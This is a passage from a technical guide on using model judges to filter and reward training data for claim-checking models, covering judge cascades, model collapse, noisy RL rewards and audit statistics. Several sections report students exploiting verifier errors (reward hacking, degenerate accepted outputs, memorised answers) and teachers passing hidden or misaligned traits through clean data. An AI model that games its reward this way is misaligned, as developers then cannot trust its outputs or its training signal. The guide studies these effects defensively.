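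*Peerify* (2026) describes a careful way to label 800 claims from peer reviews with two models and a person. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every claim. Where they disagreed, a person chose one of the labels or rejected both, without knowing which model had given which. But if both models gave a claim the same wrong label, the person did not review that claim. In the table above, only 40 unsupported claims slip through because the two teachers err independently. If the first teacher also accepted every unsupported claim that the strict teacher accepted, 100 would slip through.

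### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

Running two judges on every claim is expensive. A cascade runs a cheap judge on every claim and sends only the claims with uncertain verdicts to a second judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. If the highest probability is above a threshold, Jev's verdict stands; otherwise GPT-6 Astra decides.

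On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade passed 31% to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder questions, where Jev alone was 14 points behind GPT-6, the cascade had to pass 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost. Jev was close to GPT-6 at judging whether supplied evidence supported an answer, so a cascade should work better for most claims about a source than for mathematics or code.

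A judge's confidence is less useful for spotting its errors when a bad answer is persuasive. Jev's confidence was a weaker sign of its errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. On long prose with no reference text, every language model judge scored close to chance but remained confident.

Setting the threshold requires human labels for the project's own claims. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best left a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues cut that risk to about 5% by accepting only thresholds that looked good enough even on a pessimistic estimate from the labels. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets its thresholds to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) guarantees a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, which a threshold picked by hand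 can't do. These guarantees hold only while new claims resemble the labelled ones, so a developer has to set the threshold again after the student changes.

### Judges of different kinds, wrong on the same items

A cascade corrects an error only if the cheap judge is unsure and the stronger judge is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) tested whether Jev's unusual design makes it err on different items than ordinary language models do. The study compared Jev with fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made, mostly ratings of essays, dialogue and chatbot answers.

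They compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the other judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. In October, a second model of Jev's type, from Perplexity, gave a similar result, with 86.5% against an expected 48%. A cascade never sends these errors to the stronger judge, because the cheap judge's confidence is high, and the stronger judge would seldom correct them anyway.

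As a result, cascades that started with Jev and fell back on the fast models saved money but added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen on the test items, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Using each company's more expensive model as the fallback didn't help much. In Li and colleagues' results, too, the main benefit was lower cost.

The 96% may be too high an estimate of how often judges share real mistakes. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on those the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, which would make every judge differ from the human ratings in the same way. Checking whether a document states a date depends less on such conventions than rating an essay's quality does, so judges' errors may overlap less on factual claims.

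If the instructions are at fault, a stronger model won't fix the problem, but a person can notice what is missing. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data. The system estimates whether a model can answer quickly, needs to reason first, or is unreliable either way. It sends the unreliable cases to people, within a fixed budget, and the developers use their labels to improve the prompts and rewrite unclear rules.

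## What verifier errors do to the trained model

A developer checks claims to get a better student, so the verifier's mistakes matter because of how they change the student. Some mistakes cancel out over thousands of examples, but others teach the student a habit. In reinforcement learning, the student can also learn to produce outputs that trigger these mistakes.

### When a filter is good enough

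Training on unfiltered machine-written data can leave a model worse than the one that wrote the data, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out, for a simple case, how good a filter must be to prevent this. One model sorts examples into two classes and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. A second model trains on the kept examples.

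Out of *N* examples, the verifier keeps *N*(1 − *p*)φ correct ones and *Np*ψ wrong ones. The correct ones are in the majority if

(1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ

Adding *p*φ to both sides gives φ > *p*(φ + ψ), so the condition is

*p* < φ / (φ + ψ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the second model becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this threshold and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it. Scattered mistakes cancel out, so the model learns whatever most of the accepted examples agree on. For a claim verifier, φ is 1 minus the false reject rate and ψ is the false accept rate. Keeping *p* below the threshold then means keeping purity above 50%.

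| Verifier | φ | ψ | Share of wrong examples it can cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lenient teacher | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| First teacher | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Strict teacher | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

In the running example, 20% of the claims are unsupported, which is below every threshold in the table, so according to the theorem the developer wouldn't need a filter.

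That conclusion depends on idealised assumptions: unlimited data, two equally common classes, and a verifier that treats both classes alike and judges each example independently. It also assumes that the second model is a simple linear classifier, which outputs only the most likely answer. A language model, by contrast, tends to reproduce the mix of text it was trained on. If 9.5% of the accepted claims are unsupported, the student may well write unsupported claims at a similar rate, even though supported claims far outnumber them in its training data. The threshold is therefore better for comparing verifiers than for deciding whether one is good enough.

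It ranked verifiers correctly in Feng and colleagues' experiments. In simulations with limited data, filters with a higher threshold produced better models. With the weakest filter, about 10,000 examples gave better results than more examples did, so collecting more data doesn't always make up for a poor verifier.

They also trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. It came within 1% of the right answer for about 20% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was close enough for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked first was close enough for only 19%, so the model often failed to select a good answer it had produced.

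The original model learned from 200,000 correct examples. New models trained on 10 million of its answers, unfiltered, did worse than it did. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models began to beat the original once the filter's threshold reached about 0.65. Under the theory, that point should be the original's error rate, about 0.80, so the match is only rough.

The last experiment is closest to the work of a teacher model. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

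| Who chose the summaries | How it chose them | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| A program with the human summaries | Most words in common with the human summary | Best in every comparison |
| Llama 2, which wrote them | Least surprising to itself | Better than the original model |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3 | Least surprising to itself | About the same as choosing at random |

Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was worse at choosing among Llama 2's. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 preferred summaries that were easy to learn from, whereas Llama 3's preferences had less to do with what made Llama 2's summaries good or bad. The result adds to the evidence that a teacher's ability at a task is a weak guide to its value as a filter. It doesn't show that a model should judge its own claims, because neither model read a summary and gave a verdict on it, and the team scored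 quality by shared words, which is a poor measure of support. The threshold, calculated from the selections before any training, ranked the three correctly.

### What happens over several rounds

Many developers filter in a loop. The student generates data, the teacher filters it, and the student trains on what passes before generating more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the long-run effects of this loop.

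Their mathematical model is linear regression, in which the student estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. In one round, filtering removes noise, which improves the student's estimate, but it also pulls that estimate towards the verifier's. The student improves if the first effect is larger.

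Over many rounds, the student's estimate moves toward the verifier's. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the two shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from noise that disappears as the amount of data grows. If each round multiplied the squared distance by 0.81, ten rounds would remove 88% of it, or about 65% of the distance itself. A stricter verifier makes this happen faster but doesn't change where the student ends up. If the verifier's estimate is exactly right, the student keeps improving. If it is slightly wrong, the student improves at first and then stalls or gets worse, and if it is badly wrong, the student can end up worse than it began.

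A simplified version of the running example shows how the same thing can happen with claims. Suppose that after each round the student writes supported and unsupported claims in the same proportions as in its training data. The first teacher rejects a random 5% of supported claims in every round. The table compares two ways it could accept 40% of the unsupported claims in the first round.

| Round | Purity if it accepts a random 40% each time | Purity if it always accepts one kind and never the rest |
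|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85.7% |

In the middle column, an unsupported claim that the teacher misses in one round will probably be caught in a later one. In the last column, the first round removes every unsupported claim the teacher can detect. After that, the teacher only discards good claims, so the unsupported claims it can't detect slowly become more common. The first round looks the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether further rounds will help. Having the teacher check the same claims several times gives a partial answer, because a teacher whose mistakes never vary is closer to the last column.

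Yi and colleagues tested the theory on image and text models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With the best verifier, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so the retraining was passing information from them to the generator. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse, and without any filtering they got much worse.

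The text experiment used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news. Its summaries improved for several rounds of filtered retraining and then levelled off, while those from a copy retrained without a filter hardly changed. The verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so the experiment shows that a good filter can help repeatedly but doesn't test the effect of a teacher model that makes mistakes.

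### Errors the student copies

A student model trained to label claims can learn the teacher's mistakes directly. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that checks an AI agent's output against a long list of rules, such as whether the agent cited the regulation it applied. The model outputs yes, no or not applicable for each rule. A larger Qwen model generated the first labels for the training set of about 394,000 items. The team later replaced these with the labels of two judges from different model families, with a third to settle disagreements.

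Three of the researchers labelled 75 items without seeing the models' labels. On nine of them, all three disagreed with the Qwen teacher, and a second look confirmed that the teacher was wrong each time. The panel of judges had corrected eight of the nine. The team then asked two students, each with 4 billion parameters, about the same nine items:

| Student trained on | Result on the nine items |
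|---|---|
| The teacher's labels | Repeated the teacher's wrong label on all nine |
| The panel's labels | Gave the human majority's label on seven |

These are only nine items, and they came from the training collection, so the first student may have memorised some of the wrong labels instead of learning a general habit. However, it could also have learned a pattern, because the teacher often answered "not applicable" when the right answer was "no".

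A simpler measure of agreement would have hidden that pattern. When the researchers only distinguished "yes" from the other two labels, the teacher agreed with each person on 88% to 93% of items and the people agreed with one another on 86% to 89%, so the teacher looked as good as a person. With all three labels, it agreed with the human majority on only 73.9% of the 69 items the team could compare, against 88.4% for the panel. Developers should therefore measure agreement on the exact labels the student will learn.

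### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the student learns from differences between rewards. A supported claim earns an average reward of 1 − *r*, where *r* is the false reject rate, and an unsupported one earns *a*, the false accept rate. The difference is

*J* = (1 − *r*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *r*

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts unsupported claims more often than supported ones.

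Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?* how *J* affects training when the verifier's mistakes are random. The usual method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The push towards good answers is then *J* divided by that standard deviation. If *J* is positive, the share of bad answers keeps falling, and with enough training the student ends up as good as one trained with perfect rewards. If *J* is 0, the student doesn't improve, and if *J* is negative, bad answers increase until they replace the good ones.

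For the verifiers in the running example, the formula gives these speeds, relative to training with a perfect verifier:

| Verifier | *J* | Speed when 80% of claims are supported | Speed when 95% are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 0.55 | 60% | 45% |
| Strict teacher | 0.75 | 63% | 38% |
| Lenient teacher | 0.21 | 31% | 21% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The strict teacher is a much better filter than the first teacher, but as a source of rewards it has almost no advantage and later falls behind. Once most claims are supported, most of the variation in its rewards comes from false rejects, which obscures the useful signal. Rad and colleagues' formulas show the same effect late in training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of bad answers to a quarter without false rejects, but only to half with them.

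Experimental results are broadly consistent with the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and randomly reversed some of its rewards. The model improved when *J* was positive and got worse when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites this study and a run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received reversed rewards on 40% of its mathematics questions, making *J* only 0.2. The model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When rewards were reversed on half the questions, *J* was 0 and the model learned nothing.

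In practice, slower learning often means a worse student, because developers stop training when the budget runs out. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same *J* of 0.3. The student finished at 14.6 when most of the mistakes were false accepts and at 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Another study in the survey trained models for a fixed amount and penalized them for moving too far from their starting point. Random mistakes then lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

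Real rule checkers also cost the student some performance by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a student scored 51.8 on average when trained with the checker that Xu and colleagues audited, and 54.5 when a small model restored the correct answers the checker had rejected.

*J* doesn't fully explain how verifier errors affect the trained model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed its rewards on 30% of questions, although *J* was 0.4. Yet a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a popular test from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama could complete 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence on how much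 error student models tolerate may not apply to other model families.

### Mistakes the student can learn to cause

The chance of a random verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right. Most real errors also depend on features of the answer that the student can change, such as its wording, length or format. The error rates therefore change during training, because the student produces more of what the verifier wrongly accepts and less of what it wrongly rejects.

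*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how verifier errors affect the student model, using arithmetic problems because a program can always compute the right answer. The study added specific faults to the verifier and tracked the student's real accuracy separately from its reward.

False rejects mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. One student learned to answer in Chinese, another learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, the student gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

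False accepts did more damage. In several runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, whether or not the answer was right. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracy of one model at the end of three of these runs:

| Verifier | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No faults | 85.6% |
| Accepts anything containing a word that usually goes with sound working | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word that usually goes with a bad way of answering | 0.6% |

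In the middle row, the student plateaued because it soon put the word into every answer. Every answer then earned the same reward, which left the student nothing to learn from. In the last row, the student adopted the whole style of answer in which the word normally appears, and that style led to wrong results. Each reward then pushed it further from proper calculation, until it could hardly solve anything.

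Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome of this kind of fault depends mainly on how often the student already produces the feature that the verifier wrongly rewards, and whether answers with that feature tend to be better or worse than the student's other answers. A common feature leads to collapse if it goes with bad answers and to a plateau if it goes with good ones. A rare feature that goes with bad answers usually disappears before the student can exploit it. The student also didn't exploit the verifier's mistake in one run where the verifier made it only half the time.

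As a result, the false accept rate before training is a poor predictor of how the students will turn out. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right answer, and the students plateaued. When it accepted only numbers that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the students ended up worse. They seem to have learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided error. In all of these runs, the false accept rate climbed to nearly 100%.

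These faults were artificial, but students also learn to exploit real ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model judge accepted a short, empty phrase, and 94% of the student's outputs turned into that phrase. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed after the student started producing worthless answers that the judge accepted. The fine-tuned verifier in the section on combining checks failed in the same way.

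A student model can exploit a verifier's errors while its reward appears to show steady progress. In one study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The judge kept giving the student credit for meeting new criteria, but the share of that new credit that was wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training.

A false accept does less harm if the student can't or doesn't exploit it. The Python exercises with too few tests (see the section on rule checks) raised the student's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on other exercises by only 0.2. A weak student may never produce a wrong answer that the verifier would accept, so a verifier that was safe with one student may fail with a stronger one.

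When a verifier checks claims against a source, the student can also exploit the reward without fooling the verifier. If the reward depends only on whether the source supports each claim, the student can get the maximum reward by copying sentences from the source. A better teacher wouldn't prevent this, because the copied sentences are supported. The developer has to reward something else too, such as covering the main points in the student's own words.

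Occasionally using a more reliable verifier can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one every tenth step, students that would have plateaued mostly recovered. Students heading for collapse still collapsed, and needed the perfect verifier every second step. Most of them kept producing the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct work. No perfect verifier exists for claims about prose, so the nearest equivalent is a slower, stronger judge, which may share the first judge's faults.

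A developer can at least find out whether the problem has begun. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own outputs at the start and end of training. It makes sense to check during training too, by having people label a few dozen recently accepted claims. If the reward is rising while the share of those claims that people label supported is falling, the student is exploiting the verifier, and the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the student.

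Exploits can also reach a student through its training data. In one study in the survey, researchers trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two models began using exploits within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the solutions that hadn't truly succeeded prevented this, so an accurate check on the data is enough when the bad behaviour is visible in it.

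### Traits that pass through clean data

A teacher model can pass traits to a student through training data that never states them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student only on these lists, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

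A content check can't catch this, because the content has nothing wrong with it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and warns that a student can inherit harmful tendencies as it does harmless ones, even after a filter has removed every meaningful trace of them. Rewriting the data doesn't reliably help either. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that traits survive faithful paraphrasing and can even pass through text that contradicts them.

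The main known condition for the effect is that teacher and student come from the same base model, meaning the same network before any specialised training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect doesn't occur otherwise. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect only as most consistent with a shared base, and cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. The training method may matter too, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

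In those experiments the teacher wrote the data. A teacher that only judges gives the student far less information, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that this can be enough. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt, and another copy of the same model acted as the judge. For each list, the team calculated how much more likely the judge would be to write it when told to love a certain animal than when given a neutral instruction. The list with the largest increase became the better answer in a training pair, and the list with the smallest became the worse one.

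Training on these pairs left the student with a preference for cats 5.5 points higher than that of a student trained with a neutral judge. When the team swapped the better and worse answers, the preference was 7.9 points lower. For comparison, training on number lists written by a cat-loving teacher raised the preference by 6.5 points. Here the judge made the student more like itself, which differs from the finding in *Preference Leakage* that judges favoured students resembling them.

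The result is only a limited cause for concern about ordinary claim checking. The effect varied between animals and was weakest for pandas. Unlike most teachers, the judge didn't give verdicts in words, and the team's early tests of judges that do were inconclusive. All the number lists were also equally good, so there were no real differences in quality to outweigh the bias. When a teacher compares a claim with a source, an irrelevant preference is much less able to affect the verdict, except on borderline claims.

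Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is still a cheap precaution, and it also reduces the favouritism described under "Systematic biases of model judges", but it won't remove every risk of this kind. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer therefore has to test the trained student's behaviour, including on subjects unrelated to the training data, and compare it with the same model's behaviour before training.

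## Auditing the accepted data and correcting the figures

Testing a verifier on a reference set shows how it performs on claims that people collected before the run. The finished dataset contains new claims and perhaps new kinds of mistake, so people should also read a sample of it. This audit can expose faults while the developer still has time to remove them, and it shows how much of the data is really supported.

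### Sampling accepted and rejected items

The developer draws one random sample from the accepted claims and another from the rejected ones, mixes them, hides the verifier's verdicts and has people label the claims. The accepted sample measures purity, and the rejected sample shows how much good data the verifier discarded. The developer can calculate both error rates from the two samples after weighting them as described under "Measuring agreement with human labels".

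Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, checked both accepted and rejected images by hand. Their system creates training data for models that answer questions about images. A language model writes a question, its answer and an image description, and an image generator draws the picture. Gemini 3 Pro then checks whether the picture matches the answer. The manual audit covered all 140 attempts the system needed to collect 100 accepted images.

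| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Picture matches the answer | 99 | 10 |
| Picture doesn't match | 1 | 30 |

Of the accepted answers, 99% were correct (the purity). The check accepted 1 of 31 wrong answers, a false accept rate of 3.2%, and rejected 10 of 109 correct ones, a false reject rate of 9.2%. In the team's example of a false accept, the answer was that a sailboat's bow points left, but it points right. In a false reject, the answer was that a forklift faces the camera, which was correct.

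The team then tested whether the filter made a difference to a student model. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 1,000 accepted images and another on 1,000 unfiltered ones. The copy trained on accepted images did better on all five reported benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and the other copy scored below the untrained model on three of them. In another test, the student replaced Gemini as the verifier of its own training images. Gemini's data gave better results on two benchmarks and the student's on three, with gaps of at most 1.1 points. The audit covered only Gemini's verdicts, so it's unclear whether the student was a good verifier or whether its mistakes did little harm to the training.

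*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on a desktop computer. A model verifier had judged from the screenshots whether each task succeeded. Annotators who couldn't see its verdicts labelled 100 recordings and agreed with it on 87. The sample seems to have contained only recordings the verifier had accepted. If so, 87% is the share of accepted recordings that show successful tasks, not the verifier's overall accuracy, and about 230 of the 1,777 recordings in the training set would show failed tasks. The audit also can't show how many good recordings the verifier rejected.

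Wei and colleagues describe most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases and leave stronger verification to future work. Their system already removed doubtful steps from accepted recordings, which raised the success rates of three student models by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

### How certain the error rate is

An audit of 100 items gives only a rough error rate, so the developer should report a 95% interval, a range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The formula in most introductory textbooks works badly near 0% and 100%. For 99 valid items out of 100, it gives a range of 97.0% to 101.0%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this problem. If *p* is the share of valid items in a sample of *n*, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

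[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 99 out of 100, the interval is 94.6% to 99.8%. If the audited run was typical of the full *VisionFoundry* dataset, between about 20 and 545 of its 10,000 images don't match their answers. For the *ANCHOR* audit, the interval is 79.0% to 92.2%.

The false accept rate in *VisionFoundry* is much less certain than the purity, because it is estimated from only 31 bad images. Its interval runs from 0.6% to 16%. A developer using the same verifier with a worse image generator would need to know this rate, since more of the images would be bad.

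If people find no errors in *n* accepted claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that purity is at least 99%, a developer therefore needs to check about 300 accepted claims and find no errors.

### Choosing the auditor

An audit that repeats the verifier's own test will find no errors. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) gives an extreme example from tabular data, where programs generate extra examples of a rare class. One program accepts a generated example only if it passes a standard check, so auditing its output with the same check gave an error rate of zero. An independent test found that up to 88% of the accepted examples really belonged to the common class. Asking the teacher to review its own accepted claims with the same prompt would be a similar mistake.

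A different model can make a more independent auditor, but its error rate may differ from a person's. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for training assistants to disagree with users when necessary while remaining friendly. Each example has a good answer and several worse ones, each intended to fail in exactly one respect. A small model screened the data first, followed by graduate students. GLM-5-Turbo, which the team used nowhere else, and another graduate student then audited a random sample of what remained.

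| Fault | Found by the model | Found by the person |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is unrealistic or contradicts itself | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| The good answer distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| A worse answer doesn't provide a useful contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The model reported more faults than the person did on all nine of the detailed criteria behind these figures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was oversensitive and trust the person's figures. But the same pattern would appear if the person had overlooked faults, as some of the assessors in the TREC study did. Another person could settle this by reading the items that only the model flagged.

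By the person's count, between 4.9% and 10.8% of the examples have at least one fault, depending on how much the three types overlap. By the model's count, the range is 8.8% to 21.8%. The team doesn't report a sample size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either estimate. The team kept the data, arguing that training requires only that the good answer be better than the worse ones, so an unrealistic scenario is mostly harmless. That argument doesn't cover the most common fault, where the good answer is only slightly better than the worse ones.

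### Sorting the errors by cause

Once people have found the errors in the accepted sample, the developer sorts them by cause, because the cause determines the fix. If the splitter dropped a condition, the splitting prompt needs changing. If the teacher misread a type of sentence, the judge prompt may need an example of it. If code can recognise the fault, the developer should add a rule for it.

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this last kind. The team trained a student on programming tasks that other models had invented. The tasks had no answer key, so the team ran several models' solutions on each test input and took the most common output as correct. They then used these tests to choose the best solution to each task.

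People audited 150 random tasks and judged 90.0% well defined. They found wrong solutions in 12.7% of the tasks and wrong test outputs in 12.7%, each with an interval of about 8% to 19%. Of the wrong test outputs, 94% came from tasks that required a function but didn't specify how the program should read its input and print its result, so the expected output in their tests was empty. Before assembling the final training data, the team added a rule that rejects such tasks. If the rule removes all of them and nothing else, the share of tasks with wrong test outputs should fall to about 1%, though only another audit could confirm that. The team identified no comparable cause for the wrong solutions.

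An earlier check on borrowed data, 500 real competition tasks with known answers, had not revealed the problem. The vote mislabelled only 5.3% of test outputs, but such tasks usually specify their output format, so this fault would rarely arise there. Mixing solutions from two model families raised the accuracy of a four-way vote on real tasks from 89.9% to 92.6%.

Wu and colleagues also audited the student after reinforcement learning to check whether it had learned to exploit the tests. Of 700 programs it wrote for new problems, 60 contained memorised sample answers or a constant guess. Only one of the 60 passed the hidden tests, and that program also contained a proper solution.

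In the running example, suppose people audit 200 accepted claims and find that 19 are unsupported, 12 of them because they give a figure for the wrong year. A rule that caught all 12 without rejecting any supported claims would reduce the unsupported share of the sample from 9.5% to 3.7% (7 of 188). The developer then has to draw a fresh sample, because the rule was designed around the errors in the first one, which would overstate the rule's benefit.

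### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Developers often report the share of claims that the teacher accepts as if it were the share that is supported. In the running example, the teacher accepts 84% of the claims, but only 80% are supported. If people have audited samples of both the accepted and the rejected claims, developers can calculate the correct share from the results. In the example, 90.5% of the 8,400 accepted claims and 25% of the 1,600 rejected claims are supported, which is about 8,000 of the 10,000 claims, or 80%.

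For the next batch, the developer may have the teacher's verdicts but no new human labels. The relation between pass rate and error rates given under "Systematic biases of model judges" can then correct the pass rate, using error rates measured earlier. The usual form uses sensitivity (the share of supported claims accepted, here 95%) and specificity (the share of unsupported claims rejected, here 60%):

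share supported = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the running example, (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) again gives 0.80. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It still works if the new batch has a different share of supported claims, as long as the teacher's two error rates stay the same.

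In practice, the developer knows the error rates only from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that researchers seldom apply such corrections to language models, and that the existing methods typically treat the error rates as exactly known. They recommend an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the new verdicts and the labelled sample. A standard approximation shows how the two combine. Write *A* for the share accepted out of *N* claims, *b* for the share supported, *S* for the sensitivity measured on *n*₁ supported claims and *a* for the false accept rate measured on *n*₀ unsupported ones. The variance of the corrected estimate is about

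[*A*(1 − *A*)/*N* + *b*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *b*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀] / (*S* − *a*)²

The denominator contains *S* − *a*, the same difference that determines how fast a student learns from the teacher's rewards. As this difference shrinks, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the estimate. The table assumes 10,000 verdicts, 80% of them on supported claims, and error rates measured on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

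| Teacher | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | *S* − *a* | Margin around 80% | Estimate if *a* is measured 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | ±9 points | 78.6% |
| First | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | ±7 points | 78.0% |
| Lenient | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | ±17 points | 73.8% |
| Nearly random | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | ±99 points | None (division by zero) |

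The correction removes the first teacher's 4-point bias but leaves a margin of error of 7 points. Running the teacher on more claims would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. The regression that Jain and colleagues used was much more precise, but the labelling for it took about 200 person-hours, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary from a research centre at the National University of Singapore.

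### When the error rates change

The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the student has changed. The section on setting up the teacher described a student that improves from 80% to 90% supported claims while its remaining mistakes become subtler. The teacher's false accept rate rises from 32% to 83%, and it now accepts 93.8% of the claims. A developer who corrects this figure with the old error rates gets (0.938 − 0.32) / (0.95 − 0.32), or 98.1%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 93.8%.

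With the new rates the formula gives the right answer, but *S* − *a* is only 0.12, so the margin of error would be very wide. The developer would do better to have people label a random sample of the new claims and use those labels directly.

Error rates can also differ between kinds of claim within one batch, for instance between claims about dates and claims about causes. If the new batch has more claims about causes than the old one, the old batch's average error rate no longer applies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as true or adjusting them by rule of thumb. Its method includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and an extended version lets them vary between kinds of output, which requires enough labels for each kind.

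### Many model verdicts and a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids relying on old error rates. The developer runs the teacher on the whole batch, has people label a small random sample of the same batch, and uses the sample to measure how far the teacher's pass rate is off:

estimate = teacher's pass rate on the remaining claims + (human pass rate − teacher's pass rate) on the labelled sample

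Suppose people label 300 of the 10,000 claims and mark 237 as supported (79.0%), while the teacher accepts 250 of the same 300 (83.3%) and 84.0% of the remaining claims. The estimated share of supported claims is 84.0 + 79.0 − 83.3, or 79.7%. The formula raises the human figure of 79.0% because the teacher's lower pass rate on the sample suggests that the sample happened to be slightly worse than the batch.

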